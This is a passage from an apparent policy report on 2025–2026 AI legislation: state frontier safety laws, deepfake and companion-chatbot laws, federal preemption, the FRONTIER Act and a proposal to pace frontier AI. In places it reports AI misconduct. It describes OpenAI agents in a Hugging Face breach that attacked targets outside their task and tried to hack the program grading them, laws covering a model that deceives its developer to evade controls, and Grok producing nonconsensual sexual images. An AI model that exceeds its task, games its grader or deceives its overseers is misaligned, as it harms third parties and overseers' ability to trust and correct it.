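Some of SB 53's changes from SB 1047 answer specific criticisms. The revenue threshold resolves most of the dispute about startups, and leaving out a shutdown rule removes the dispute about open models. SB 53 also fixes a weakness of SB 1047 by letting the attorney general fine a large company for failing to publish or follow its framework, even if nobody has been hurt. Under SB 1047, the large fines would have required harm or an imminent threat.

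The other changes look more like dilution. None of the three laws includes SB 1047's ban on releasing a model that poses an unreasonable risk. A $1 million fine under SB 53 is 0.2 percent of yearly revenue for a company that barely meets the revenue threshold, and it is trivial for the largest companies. New York originally set its penalties at $10 million and $30 million, but the amendment cut both by 90 percent, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California*. Simplifying compliance is a reason to match California's definitions and deadlines, but not its low fines.

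SB 53's definition of a reportable incident is also much narrower. SB 1047 would have covered a model acting on its own or a critical failure of controls if it demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm. SB 53 covers theft of a model or loss of control over one only if someone dies or is injured. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if this materially increases the risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to produce such behavior. OpenAI's July 2026 breach of Hugging Face apparently injured nobody, so whether the company had to report it to California probably depends on the deception provision. New York adopted the same definition, so its shorter deadline would not apply to incidents that the definition excludes.

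California's legislature also kept more control over changes to the computing threshold in SB 53. SB 1047 would have let a state agency update the threshold every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a change, which the legislature must then pass. By that time, companies may be training dangerous models with less computing power.

The narrower laws have made later steps easier in at least one case. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes a template shared by California, New York and Illinois, to which Illinois added the outside audits that California had dropped. The audits start in 2028, which gives auditors time to develop standards. The lack of such standards was one of the better objections to California's bill in 2024. New York set up a dedicated office and charges the companies for its costs. Such an office may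 keep working after public attention fades, as Downs would have expected. The states passed these laws while the federal government was trying to override state AI laws, so legislators had reason to choose rules that companies would eventually accept.

A few determined sponsors seem to explain these laws better than general alarm among state politicians does. In *Regulating AI: Where U.S. State Policy and HCI (Mis)align*, Nino Migineishvili and colleagues analyzed reports by AI committees in 18 states. The committees acknowledged risks but consistently gave more weight to benefits, and their discussions of risk were usually brief and vague. These reports don't show how legislators would vote, and they covered AI in general, not just frontier models. California's senate passed an early version of SB 1047 by 32 votes to 1, so legislators who write mostly about benefits may still support a safety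 bill when a colleague introduces one. Voting for a bill is also easier if they expect the governor to make the hard decision.

By 2026 a governor could present such a law as an achievement. The Daily Herald reported that before signing SB 315, Pritzker, another possible presidential candidate, blamed federal inaction on politicians "captive to special interests". According to Dougherty (2026), lawmakers estimated that the three states make up about 40 percent of the American AI market, so their rules may in effect apply nationwide.

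### The first year

Only SB 53 was in force during 2026, and it produces little public evidence about compliance. Incident reports and companies' assessments of the risks from internal use of their models are exempt from public records requests. The state's first summary of incidents is due in January 2027 and will not include company names. *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026) reported that large developers could already register in New York.

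Promises that companies write themselves can be hard to enforce, as one early dispute shows. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of releasing a coding model, GPT-5.3-Codex, without safeguards that the company's framework required. OpenAI denied breaking the law and said the framework's wording was ambiguous. SB 53 forbids a large developer to break its framework but lets it decide most of the contents, so a vague promise is safer for the company than a precise one. Illinois-style audits could expose vague promises, but auditors who check only compliance cannot make a company promise more.

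The sponsors now want something stronger than their state laws. After the Hugging Face breach, Wiener, Bores and Daniel Didech, who sponsored the Illinois law, asked AI companies to agree to pace AI development, with independent checks, until safety research catches up. *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, from the Office of Senator Scott Wiener, calls their three laws the strongest in the country, but none of them can require a company to slow down.

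## Why laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots moved faster

In 2025 Congress made it a federal crime to publish fake sexual images, with a House vote of 409 to 2, but by late 2026 it had still passed no law on frontier AI safety. States passed chatbot laws within a year of the first prominent lawsuit by a bereaved family, and the EU banned "nudifier" tools about six months after a scandal. Some equally popular bills about the same harms have stalled, so public sympathy for the victims cannot be the whole explanation.

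### School deepfakes and the Take It Down Act

A sexual deepfake is a realistic fake that shows a real person naked or in a sexual act. In October 2023, a student in Aledo, Texas, made fake nudes from classmates' ordinary photos and posted them on Snapchat. One girl's family spent months trying to get Snapchat to remove the images. According to My Privacy Blog's *The Take It Down Act*, this case led to the act of that name, which Senator Ted Cruz of Texas introduced in June 2024.

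By far the most famous case came in between, but the federal bill it prompted has not become law. In January 2024, fake sexual images of the singer Taylor Swift spread on X, where one post had more than 45 million views before the company removed it. Within a week, senators from both parties introduced the DEFIANCE Act, which would let victims sue the people responsible. The Senate passed it that July and again in January 2026, but the House had not taken it up by mid-November, as Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Senators still see NDAA as chance for online safety legislation*.

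Cruz's bill did better, and President Trump signed it on May 19, 2025. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) explains that the law makes it a crime to knowingly publish an intimate image of an identifiable person without consent, whether the image is real or fake. If the victim is an adult, prosecutors must also show that the publisher intended harm or caused it. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or three if the victim is a minor. Platforms must remove an image within 48 hours of a valid request and make reasonable efforts to remove identical copies. They had a year to prepare, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, began enforcing the removal rule in May 2026.

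Much of this had been proposed years earlier. States had been passing laws against such images for over a decade, and in 2022 Congress gave victims a right to sue, though it is unclear whether that right covers fakes. Members of Congress had proposed a federal criminal law as early as 2016, and a House bill specifically about deepfakes dates from May 2023, before the Aledo case. The 48-hour rule fits that family's experience more closely than the criminal penalties do. As with the drug law of 1938, a shocking case seems to have influenced the content of a law that already had supporters.

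### The Grok images

In late December 2025, X users discovered that Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, would undress people in photos on request. Grok posted the results as public replies, so one service both made and distributed the images. AI Forensics, a research group, examined 50,000 posts mentioning Grok from the last week of the year. More than half showed people in "minimal attire", and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women, according to Computer Weekly. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites an estimate of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

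Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok in the second week of January. On January 12, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom (2026), opened a formal investigation of X, which could lead to a fine of up to 10 percent of the company's worldwide revenue. Three days later, X said it had stopped the Grok account from making such images. The British government also promised to bring into force a ban on creating them that Parliament had passed the previous June.

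The scandal's clearest effect on legislation was in the EU. The Commission had proposed amendments to the AI Act before the scandal, and they did not ban nudifiers. The Parliament pushed for a ban, and the final text covers AI systems that lack adequate safeguards against making such images, according to European Parliament Research. The scandal probably influenced the law, since legislators changed a pending bill to address what had happened.

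Enforcement has been slower. In October 2026 Ofcom's investigation reached the stage of deciding whether X broke the law, according to The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026). The same article cites Reuters' finding that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users said the subjects had not consented. Under Britain's Online Safety Act, Ofcom can investigate images that appear on X but not the standalone Grok service for generating them, according to Digital Watch's *Ofcom expands scrutiny of X over Grok deepfake concerns*.

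Vergnolle questions whether the EU needed a new ban. Its Digital Services Act already required X to assess the risks of its services, yet X never mentioned Grok in its three annual reports, and in one it rated the spread of child abuse material a "low risk item". This argument is good for X but weaker for a small nudifier app with no social network attached, since the risk assessment duties apply only to very large platforms and search engines.

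### Lawsuits over companion chatbots

A companion chatbot plays a friend, a partner or a fictional character. In February 2024 a 14-year-old boy in Florida died by suicide after months of conversations with one on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company that October. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over their son's death. At a Senate hearing the next month, they alleged that ChatGPT had coached him into suicide, and Garcia testified about her son, as eWeek's *Senate Panel Votes 22-0 to Restrict AI Chatbots for Children* recounts. OpenAI denies responsibility. Character.AI agreed to settle with Garcia in January 2026, so no jury decided whether its chatbot had caused the boy's death.

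States acted first. In May 2025, New York required companion chatbots to respond to signs of suicidal thoughts and to remind users that they are not talking to a human. California's SB 243, which Governor Newsom signed on October 13, 2025, has similar rules. It also requires chatbots to remind minors every three hours to take a break, and it lets injured users sue.

On the same day, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, saying it could "unintentionally lead to a total ban" on minors using these products. The bill originally would have required developers to have their products audited for safety, according to Transformer's *Why pressure on AI child safety could also address frontier risks*, but legislators had weakened it before the veto.

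Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the GUARD Act in October 2025. It would ban AI companions for minors, require age checks, and punish companies whose chatbots engage in sexual conduct with minors or encourage them to hurt themselves. Hawley's office reported in *Senator Hawley’s GUARD Act to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots Passes Committee* (2026) that the Judiciary Committee approved the bill 22–0 on April 30, 2026, while bereaved parents watched.

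In June the House voted 267–117 to pass a broader children's bill that includes parental controls for chatbots. Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026) describes the compromise behind it. In August a Senate committee unanimously approved a competing package with "family accounts" (Birnbaum, *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate*, 2026). The chambers disagreed mainly about how far to hold social media platforms liable, and the chatbot rules were in the same bills. None of these bills had become law by mid-November.

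Character.AI had meanwhile barred minors from open-ended chats in November 2025. The lawsuits and publicity changed its product before Congress changed anything.

### Why some bills passed and others stalled

The table measures time from the first widely reported case to the signing of a law, or to mid-November 2026 if there was none.

| First case | What was already waiting | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
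| Aledo deepfakes, October 2023 | Federal bills since 2016; many state laws | Take It Down Act, May 2025 | 19 months |
| Taylor Swift deepfakes, January 2024 | 2022 right to sue; 2023 deepfake bill | DEFIANCE Act, passed by the Senate only | None after 34 months |
| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | California's 2018 law on undisclosed bots | New York law, May 2025; SB 243, October 2025 | 7 and 12 months |
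| Garcia's lawsuit, October 2024 | No comparable federal law | GUARD Act and other federal bills | None after 25 months |
| Grok images, December 2025 | EU amendments without a ban | EU ban, signed July 2026 | 6 months |

These laws moved faster when a suitable bill was already under way, as in the EU, or when one party controlled the legislature, as in New York and California. Those conditions helped more than having an older bill, which did not guarantee speed. Laws on sexual deepfakes and companion chatbots were also not always faster than frontier AI laws. In California, the frontier safety law (SB 53) and the companion chatbot law (SB 243) both took about nine months from introduction to signature. The difference was bigger in Congress, and in how long supporters of frontier legislation had to work before a version became law.

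These harms all have identifiable victims. A parent can explain in a single post what happened to a child and which company was involved. Nobody can yet tell such a story about loss of control. Child safety also appeals to both parties. Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, told Semafor that "we made this mistake with social media companies". In the same article, OpenAI's chief political strategist, Chris Lehane, called children's safety the issue the public cares about most.

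But the DEFIANCE Act and the GUARD Act also have sympathetic victims and bipartisan support. The Take It Down Act differs in how little it demands of companies. They do not have to redesign anything, check anyone's age or face new lawsuits from victims. Technology companies joined victims' advocates and police groups in supporting it, according to Honigman's *The Take It Down Act*, and First Lady Melania Trump campaigned for it. Newsom's decisions of October 13 also suggest that less demanding bills become law more easily. He had two bills about the same harm before him and signed the one that demanded less.

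The role of engagement ranking is less clear. The Swift and Grok images spread on X, but the chatbot cases became known through court filings, newspapers and hearings. Harm to children also moved legislators long before social media feeds existed. The Foundation for American Innovation's *On AI and Children* points out that early internet regulations were largely about protecting children. Social media may have spread these stories faster, but they would probably have reached Congress anyway.

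### Objections about speech, privacy and drafting

The Take It Down Act gives platforms an incentive to remove too much. A platform risks an FTC case if it ignores a valid request, but it is immune from lawsuits over the removal if it deletes a lawful photo in good faith. Critics cited by the Congressional Research Service object that the person who posted the photo cannot appeal. The highest courts of six states have upheld laws against publishing intimate images without consent, but those rulings do not settle whether the removal rule is constitutional. Victims have good reason to oppose appeals that keep an image online while it spreads, but Congress could have allowed appeals after removal with little harm to them.

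Free speech groups make a broader objection to the children's bills. Carolyn Iodice of the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression told Roll Call that the government may pursue harmful users but may not redesign the places where people speak. Representative Jake Auchincloss, a Democrat who wants age limits built into devices, told Semafor that supporters should reframe the issue as public health. That may win votes, but it leaves the constitutional question open. Courts have barely begun to decide how far free speech law protects a chatbot's output. In May 2025, at an early stage of Garcia's case, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat the chatbot's output as protected speech.

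Age limits also create a privacy problem, because a company cannot identify children without checking adults too. Joe Mullin of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, expects companies to rely on driver's licenses, passports and face scans. Checking ages on the device could at least spare users from giving documents to every website. Leicht, in *AI & Child Safety*, doubts that age limits would work, since children lie about their age, borrow accounts, or move to less careful products. If he is right, the people who obey the rules would lose the most privacy.

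Some evidence supports the charge of hasty drafting. The removal section of the Take It Down Act mentions only "intimate visual depictions", while the criminal section also lists "digital forgeries". A court could decide that platforms need not remove deepfakes, although the Congressional Research Service gives good reasons for reading the law as requiring removal. *Everything You Need to Know About the Take It Down Act*, by the victims' law firm C.A. Goldberg, warns that people whose faces are not visible may lack protection. But slower drafting might not have prevented these problems. Britain took more than four years to turn its first online safety proposals into law, and that law still failed to cover standalone image generators.

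### Do these laws help with frontier risks?

Some people who worry about catastrophic AI risks hope child safety rules will lead to broader ones. Danny Weiss of Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group, told Transformer that companies should test AI products before children use them, just as they test car seats. A regulator that can demand such tests could later ask whether a model helps people build weapons. Weiss also said the focus on children had brought safety into a conversation that was otherwise about beating China.

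The laws passed so far contain little of this. The Take It Down Act gives the FTC experience with removal requests, and SB 243 produces reports about suicide prevention, but neither requires anyone to test a model for dangerous capabilities. The proposal that came closest, the audit in AB 1064, did not become law. Even a good testing program for child safety might not transfer easily to testing for dangerous capabilities. *Position*, a paper on child safety from the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that existing AI safety methods depend on data access and evaluations that the law and ethics restrict for child abuse material.

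The political alliances have been more useful. According to Point of View, the Future of Life Institute, which organized the 2023 pause letter, joined a coalition with child-safety groups. Such groups helped defeat the proposed moratorium on state AI laws in 2025.

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, worries about separate laws for each risk. He told Transformer that he would prefer federal transparency and audit requirements that cover risks to children, among others. Others fear that legislators will pass a children's law and think they have dealt with AI. Mollenkamp reported that a Senate subcommittee had spent much of the 2025–2026 Congress on harms to children online, including from chatbots. But Congress had passed no frontier safety law before these cases either, so it is hard to show that they displaced one.

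Several facts count against the idea that these laws displaced work on frontier AI. Newsom signed SB 53, on frontier AI, and SB 243, on companion chatbots, two weeks apart. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act, its frontier safety bill, a month after the state's chatbot law. In Congress, Hawley and Blumenthal proposed government testing of advanced AI systems a month before they introduced the GUARD Act, which covers chatbots. Another frontier bill, the FRONTIER Act, was pending in August 2026, when one House member responded to the breach of Hugging Face by seeking to add rules on containing AI systems (Kelley, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*, 2026).

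A narrow law can still be useful to a politician who opposes broader ones. Cruz sponsored both the Take It Down Act and the moratorium on state AI laws, and could point to the Act when critics accused him of leaving people unprotected. Politicians can also offer child safety laws in exchange for limits on other AI regulation. In June 2026 the White House was negotiating a package that would pass children's online safety bills and block state AI regulation for three years (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). Senator Marsha Blackburn, who had led the fight against the moratorium a year earlier, was working on the text. Depending on its wording, such a deal could have suspended the frontier AI laws in California and New York in return for protections that have little to do with catastrophic risk.

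## The attempt to stop states from regulating AI

When the White House was negotiating the package in June 2026, the Trump administration and its allies in Congress had been trying to block state AI laws for a year. They had already tried a budget bill, a defense bill and an executive order. Many Republican governors opposed blocking state laws, and polls suggest that most voters did too, but Republican leaders in Washington kept trying.

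### A ban inside a budget bill

In May 2025, Republicans on the House Energy and Commerce Committee added a moratorium on state AI laws to President Trump's main budget bill. It would have barred states for ten years from enforcing most laws written specifically for AI. The moratorium covered far more than frontier AI. It also threatened laws on hiring software, chatbots and deepfakes, and it included no federal rules to replace them.

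The House passed the whole bill on May 22 by 215 votes to 214. No Democrat voted for it, and the two Republicans who voted against it were worried about the deficit. A Republican who disliked the moratorium could stop it only by voting against the president's tax cuts. Some had not noticed it. On June 3 Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene of Georgia, then one of Trump's best-known supporters, wrote on X that she had not known about the provision and would have voted no if she had. A no vote from her would have defeated the bill, although party leaders would probably have changed the text or found another vote first.

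Senate rules protect a budget bill from the 60-vote requirement only if its provisions affect the budget. Ted Cruz, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, therefore turned the ban into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of $500 million in new broadband funding would have to stop enforcing their AI laws. Opponents warned that the wording might also put at risk money from the existing $42 billion broadband program.

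Senator Marsha Blackburn objected partly on behalf of musicians. Her state, Tennessee, had passed the ELVIS Act in 2024 to protect performers from AI imitations of their voices. On June 29 she and Cruz agreed to shorten the moratorium to five years and to exempt laws on child safety and on people's voices and likenesses. But the exemptions did not cover laws that placed an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI. Child-safety groups pointed out that a company could claim such a burden from almost any rule that forced it to change a product.

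Blackburn abandoned the compromise the next day, saying it could let big technology companies keep exploiting "kids, creators, and conservatives". Before dawn on July 1, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove the moratorium. Cruz voted to remove it too, and only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voted to keep it.

### What the 99 to 1 vote proves

The House passed the moratorium less than six weeks before the Senate rejected it, and the Senate was probably much closer to an even split than the final count suggests. *As the US Midterms Approach, AI Is Going to Emerge* (Sanders and Schneier, 2026) nevertheless describes Congress as "essentially unanimous" in defeating the moratorium.

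The Senate had 53 Republicans and 47 members who voted with the Democrats. If all 47 voted to remove the moratorium, they needed four Republicans for a majority. Josh Hawley and Ron Johnson had publicly opposed the moratorium, and Susan Collins supported removing it. Based on these public positions, Blackburn would be the fourth, which explains why Cruz was willing to concede so much to her. Other Republicans may have objected privately, but the moratorium had a chance while she supported the compromise.

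Once she withdrew, the moratorium's remaining supporters who expected to lose had little to gain by voting against child-safety groups and their own governors. The 99–1 vote is therefore good evidence that few senators wanted to be seen supporting the moratorium, but poor evidence of how many opposed it. The result could have been the same whether 49 Republicans would have accepted the moratorium or almost no senators wanted it.

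Republican leaders' later actions are more informative. They tried again within five months, so they clearly still supported the idea, but they never brought the second version to a vote.

### Who opposed it

Forty state attorneys general from both parties wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium in May 2025. On June 27, seventeen Republican governors, led by Sarah Huckabee Sanders of Arkansas, asked congressional leaders to remove it. Many of these governors had signed AI laws that they would have had to stop enforcing. AI safety groups wanted to protect the frontier AI bills then moving through California and New York. The industry was divided. Anthropic's Dario Amodei argued in the *New York Times* that a ten-year moratorium was too blunt.

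The moratorium's breadth seems to have created this coalition. A ban on nearly all state AI laws threatened something each group valued, including musicians' and child-safety groups that may have had no particular interest in testing AI for biological weapons risks. Later proposals exempted many of these groups' issues, which left AI safety groups with fewer allies.

Populist conservatives had a different complaint. Many believe that large technology companies censor the right, and they saw no reason to free those companies from state law. At the end of June 2025, the conservative lawyer Mike Davis appeared on *War Room*, Steve Bannon's daily broadcast, and urged its audience to call their senators. The argument resumed in November, when House leaders considered putting preemption in the annual defense bill. On November 18, Trump wrote that the country "MUST have one Federal Standard" (Jung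 2026, *Compromise Necessary but Not Sufficient for AI Preemption*). The same day, Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida wrote on X that stripping states of the power to regulate AI was "a subsidy to Big Tech".

David Sacks, the venture capitalist who advised Trump on AI, answered the critics in a long post on X on December 8. He argued that AI is interstate commerce, because a company may train a model in one state, run it in another and sell it in all fifty. He also tried to reassure conservatives about children, creators, censorship and local communities facing new data centers. Blackburn had named three of those four subjects when she abandoned the compromise.

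These posts and broadcasts may have influenced the Senate. Blackburn changed her mind within about a day, although the text of the compromise had not changed, so she was most likely responding to the reaction to it. But she heard from child-safety groups and musicians as well as *War Room* listeners. She also had another reason to side with her state, since she announced a campaign for governor of Tennessee five weeks later. Nobody seems to have tested whether engagement ranking made any difference, and people who choose to watch a daily broadcast do not need a feed to find it.

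### Voters and the party line

Sanders and Schneier cite a May 2025 survey in which more than 70 percent of likely voters wanted both state and federal regulators involved in AI policy. In a December poll, support for more AI regulation exceeded opposition by 48 points. Neither question was directly about preemption, but one in a November poll for the Institute for Family Studies was. Respondents opposed preemption by about three to one, and opponents also outnumbered supporters among Trump voters. The institute is a conservative group that campaigned against preemption, so the poll's wording may have been slanted, but the margin is large.

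Republican voters could not easily follow their leaders' cues on preemption, because the president and his advisers supported it while DeSantis, Bannon and the voters' own governors opposed it. This probably made it safer for Republican senators to disagree with Trump on AI than on issues where the party was more united, such as immigration.

The disagreement has continued partly because ambitious Republicans are not sure which side will win. Semafor describes Vice President Vance as having deep ties to the technology industry and roots in the part of the party that distrusts corporate power. An unnamed critic of the industry told the outlet that Vance had worked privately to soften the White House's hostility to regulation. Sanders and Schneier expected Trump's support for the companies to strain his populist coalition. By late 2026 that support had caused some public quarrels and a few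 lost votes in Congress, but no lasting break.

### Acting without Congress

In early December 2025, House leaders gave up on using the defense bill to block state AI laws. On December 11, Trump signed Executive Order 14365, which directed the attorney general to create a task force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. The order also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some of their broadband money. Trump also directed his advisers to draft legislation for Congress that would override state AI laws, with exceptions for laws on child safety, data centers and states' own purchases of AI.

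An executive order avoids the Senate vote that defeated the moratorium, but it cannot cancel a state law. DeSantis made this point on X three days before Trump signed the order, and Alan Butler, who heads the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), repeated it afterward. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) lists the administration's later moves. On July 1, 2026, for instance, the Federal Trade Commission sought comments on a statement that federal rules already override conflicting state laws, such as Colorado's. EPIC replied that the commission has no power to preempt state law.

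New York's governor signed the RAISE Act later in the month of the order, and Illinois enacted its frontier law in July. Sanders and Schneier therefore exaggerated when they wrote that the order had "neutered" the states.

Colorado is the most plausible example of a state that retreated. In 2024 it passed a broad law against discrimination by AI systems. The Justice Department and Musk's xAI sued over it, and in May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based on giving people notice. EPIC complained that the replacement removed many of the original law's safety and testing requirements. However, Polis had been asking for changes since he signed the original, and the legislature had already delayed it once, so the lawsuits probably sped up a retreat that had already begun.

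On March 20, 2026, the White House recommended that Congress preempt state laws that impose "undue burdens" on AI but leave states some authority, according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. Semafor reported that the White House also recommended age checks that are commercially reasonable and protect privacy. The House moratorium a year earlier had offered nothing on child safety. This concession matches the objections that helped defeat the moratorium, so the opposition seems to have changed what the administration asked for, although the administration still sought preemption.

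### The argument over fifty sets of rules

AI companies argue that fifty different state regimes would slow development and give China an advantage, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). The claim about slower development has some merit. The strictest large state may end up setting the rules for everyone, including people who cannot vote there. Complying with different definitions and deadlines also costs money without necessarily making anyone safer, and a small company may avoid some states.

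For frontier safety, though, the patchwork is still small. Only three states have such laws, and they share a template, so a company that follows the strictest version of each rule largely complies with all three. Most state AI bills never pass, and many of those that do concern government purchasing or election ads. The claim about China also needs more evidence than its supporters usually give. Publishing a safety framework costs very little compared with training a frontier model, and a Chinese company that sells its models in California must also follow California law.

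Many opponents of the moratorium would accept a single national standard if it were a good one. They objected to removing state rules first and hoping Congress would replace them later. Companies might well stop asking for a federal law once they no longer had state laws to escape.

### The FRONTIER Act

On June 4, 2026, two House members, California Republican Jay Obernolte and Massachusetts Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft bill called the Great American AI Act. It would have stopped states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, and DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that it could override state laws on frontier AI. Industry, labor and civil society groups all had reasons to oppose it, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026). Public Citizen's *Obernolte-Trahan Bill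 Strips States Authority to Protect Consumers, Workers, and Children* objected that it would leave oversight to a federal government that had repeatedly failed to pass meaningful protections.

On July 23 Obernolte and Trahan introduced a narrower bill, H.R. 9925, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier also has the duties of the tiers above it in the table.

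| Tier | Who is in it | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun training, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; pay for a yearly outside audit; report regularly on risks from internal use |
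| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed assessor to judge at least every six months whether its safeguards are adequate |

The bill is stronger than the state laws in several ways. Companies would have to report any loss of control over a frontier model, whereas California's law covers such an incident only if someone dies or is injured. The maximum fine of $1 million applies to each day of a violation, so ignoring a duty for a month could cost about $30 million. The assessors for the largest companies would also judge whether a company's framework is good enough, while Illinois's auditors will check only whether the company follows it.

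The assessor's advice would not be binding, however. A company would have to explain how it will respond, and the assessor would have to say whether the response is adequate, but the bill sets no fine for inadequate safeguards as such. If the danger became imminent, the secretary of commerce could suspend the development, release or internal use of a model for up to 45 days, followed by renewable periods of 90 days. Breaking such an order could cost $10 million a day, and a willful violation could lead to ten years in prison. This power is close to the trigger described earlier, but it would belong to a cabinet secretary whom the president can dismiss. The bill would also forbid every other federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model on these grounds by any other means.

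In return, states could not impose "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning catastrophic risk disclosure, outside audits or incident reporting. They could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and apply general laws that do not single out AI developers. Those exceptions would protect most of what Blackburn's allies had fought for in 2025. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois deal mainly with disclosure, audits and incident reporting, so the bill would probably displace much of them, although a court might have to decide what "new" means.

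Unlike the June draft, this version of preemption would never expire. It would take effect immediately, but companies would have a year to publish their federal frameworks, so for part of that year a developer might have to follow neither state nor federal rules. Officials could raise the 10²⁶ threshold, but only Congress could lower it.

Some policy groups that had disliked the June draft welcomed the new one. Nat Purser of AVERI, an organization that works on AI auditing, praised its narrower preemption and its audits in a statement published by Capitol Releases. OpenAI had just disclosed that its models had breached Hugging Face, and Representative Erin Houchin cited the incident in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), published by Rep. Jay Obernolte's office. The breach helped the sponsors promote the bill, but it cannot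 explain why they wrote it, because they had been working on the legislation since at least June.

### After the November elections

The House referred the bill to two committees. Committees approved 11 AI bills over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). Bills that Congress has not passed by early January 2027 will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that Democrats will control.

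On November 19, about two weeks after the elections, Trahan published a summary of a revised bill with "floor preemption", Broadband Breakfast reported. The federal act would override state laws that protect people less than it does but leave stronger ones in place. Critics had wanted this since the summer, but Trahan adopted the idea only when her party no longer needed Republican votes to pass a bill in the House. The timing and content of the change suggest that the election influenced it.

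A floor would be difficult to apply. Suppose a state gives companies 15 days to report an incident but counts many more events as incidents than the federal law does. Either rule could reasonably be called more protective, and a company would want to know before an incident which one to follow.

A floor also gives the industry much less of what it wants, since states could keep adding stricter rules. Some Republicans who supported the July bill because it set a single standard may withdraw their support, and supporters will still need 60 votes in the Senate and Trump's signature. Axios noted in *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026) that the White House has been skeptical of strict requirements on companies. Smith thinks in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* (2026) that the elections could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

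State frontier AI laws stand unless Congress overrides them, so inaction in Congress, which usually helps opponents of safety rules, now helps the states. The companies therefore need a new federal law, and Democrats can ask for stricter safety duties in exchange for it.

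## The 2026 proposal to slow frontier AI and Washington's response

In September 2026 the head of Anthropic proposed slowing frontier AI development, and the leaders of its main rivals publicly agreed almost at once. The president rejected the idea within two days. By early December the federal government still had no rule limiting how fast companies could develop more capable models, though in June it had forced two models off the market without asking Congress.

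### The June order and the withdrawn models

President Trump signed an executive order on frontier AI and cybersecurity on June 2, which Davis Wright Tremaine described as a marked change from his largely hands-off approach. He had pulled an earlier version over concerns that it would hurt American competitiveness, according to Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*. Under the final version, as the law firm Pillsbury describes it, the director of the National Security Agency decides whether a model is powerful enough to count as a "covered frontier model", and the developer may then give the government access to it for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The order is meant to help the government, developers and critical infrastructure operators find and fix weaknesses in software.

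The executive order does not require any company to take part. Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained* quotes a clause that rules out any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (Daily, Halse and colleagues, 2026) reports that the White House posted on social media that it was not conducting oversight of AI models. Senator Bernie Sanders wrote on X that Trump's acknowledgment of a real threat was "good news", but that a voluntary order did almost nothing to protect people. California Insider reported a similar reaction from Governor Newsom.

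On June 12, ten days after disclaiming any licensing requirement, the administration used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. Anthropic restored them on July 1. OpenAI also limited the initial release of its next model, GPT-5.6, at the government's request. *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Lawfare, October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

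Congress wrote the export control laws mainly to keep sensitive technology away from foreign rivals, and they contain no safety test for AI models. Even so, the Commerce Department used them to keep two products off the market for nineteen days without a vote or a new agency. This makes it hard to argue later in the year that Washington had no means of slowing anyone down. But it had no public standard, and The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information about its testing framework. Companies can't build safeguards to meet an unpublished requirement, and the public can't tell whether officials apply the same requirement to every company.

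### What Amodei proposed

Anthropic had supported the state transparency laws, but by 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, thought transparency was no longer enough. In an essay that year, he called for binding rules modeled on those of the Federal Aviation Administration, which requires technical testing of aircraft. On September 12, he published a second proposal, to slow frontier AI development.

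In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because companies were using AI to build the next generation of AI. He feared that this process, called recursive self-improvement, could outpace people's ability to understand and control the results. The second was the breach of Hugging Face in July, in which a group of OpenAI's agents attacked targets unrelated to their task and tried to hack the program that was grading them. The damage was small, but Amodei worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable group could take over much of the internet's computers and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

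That forecast is his own judgment, and he runs a company that sells AI. But the behavior he extrapolates from did happen, and he admitted that Anthropic had seen similar, less severe incidents.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take strictly in order:

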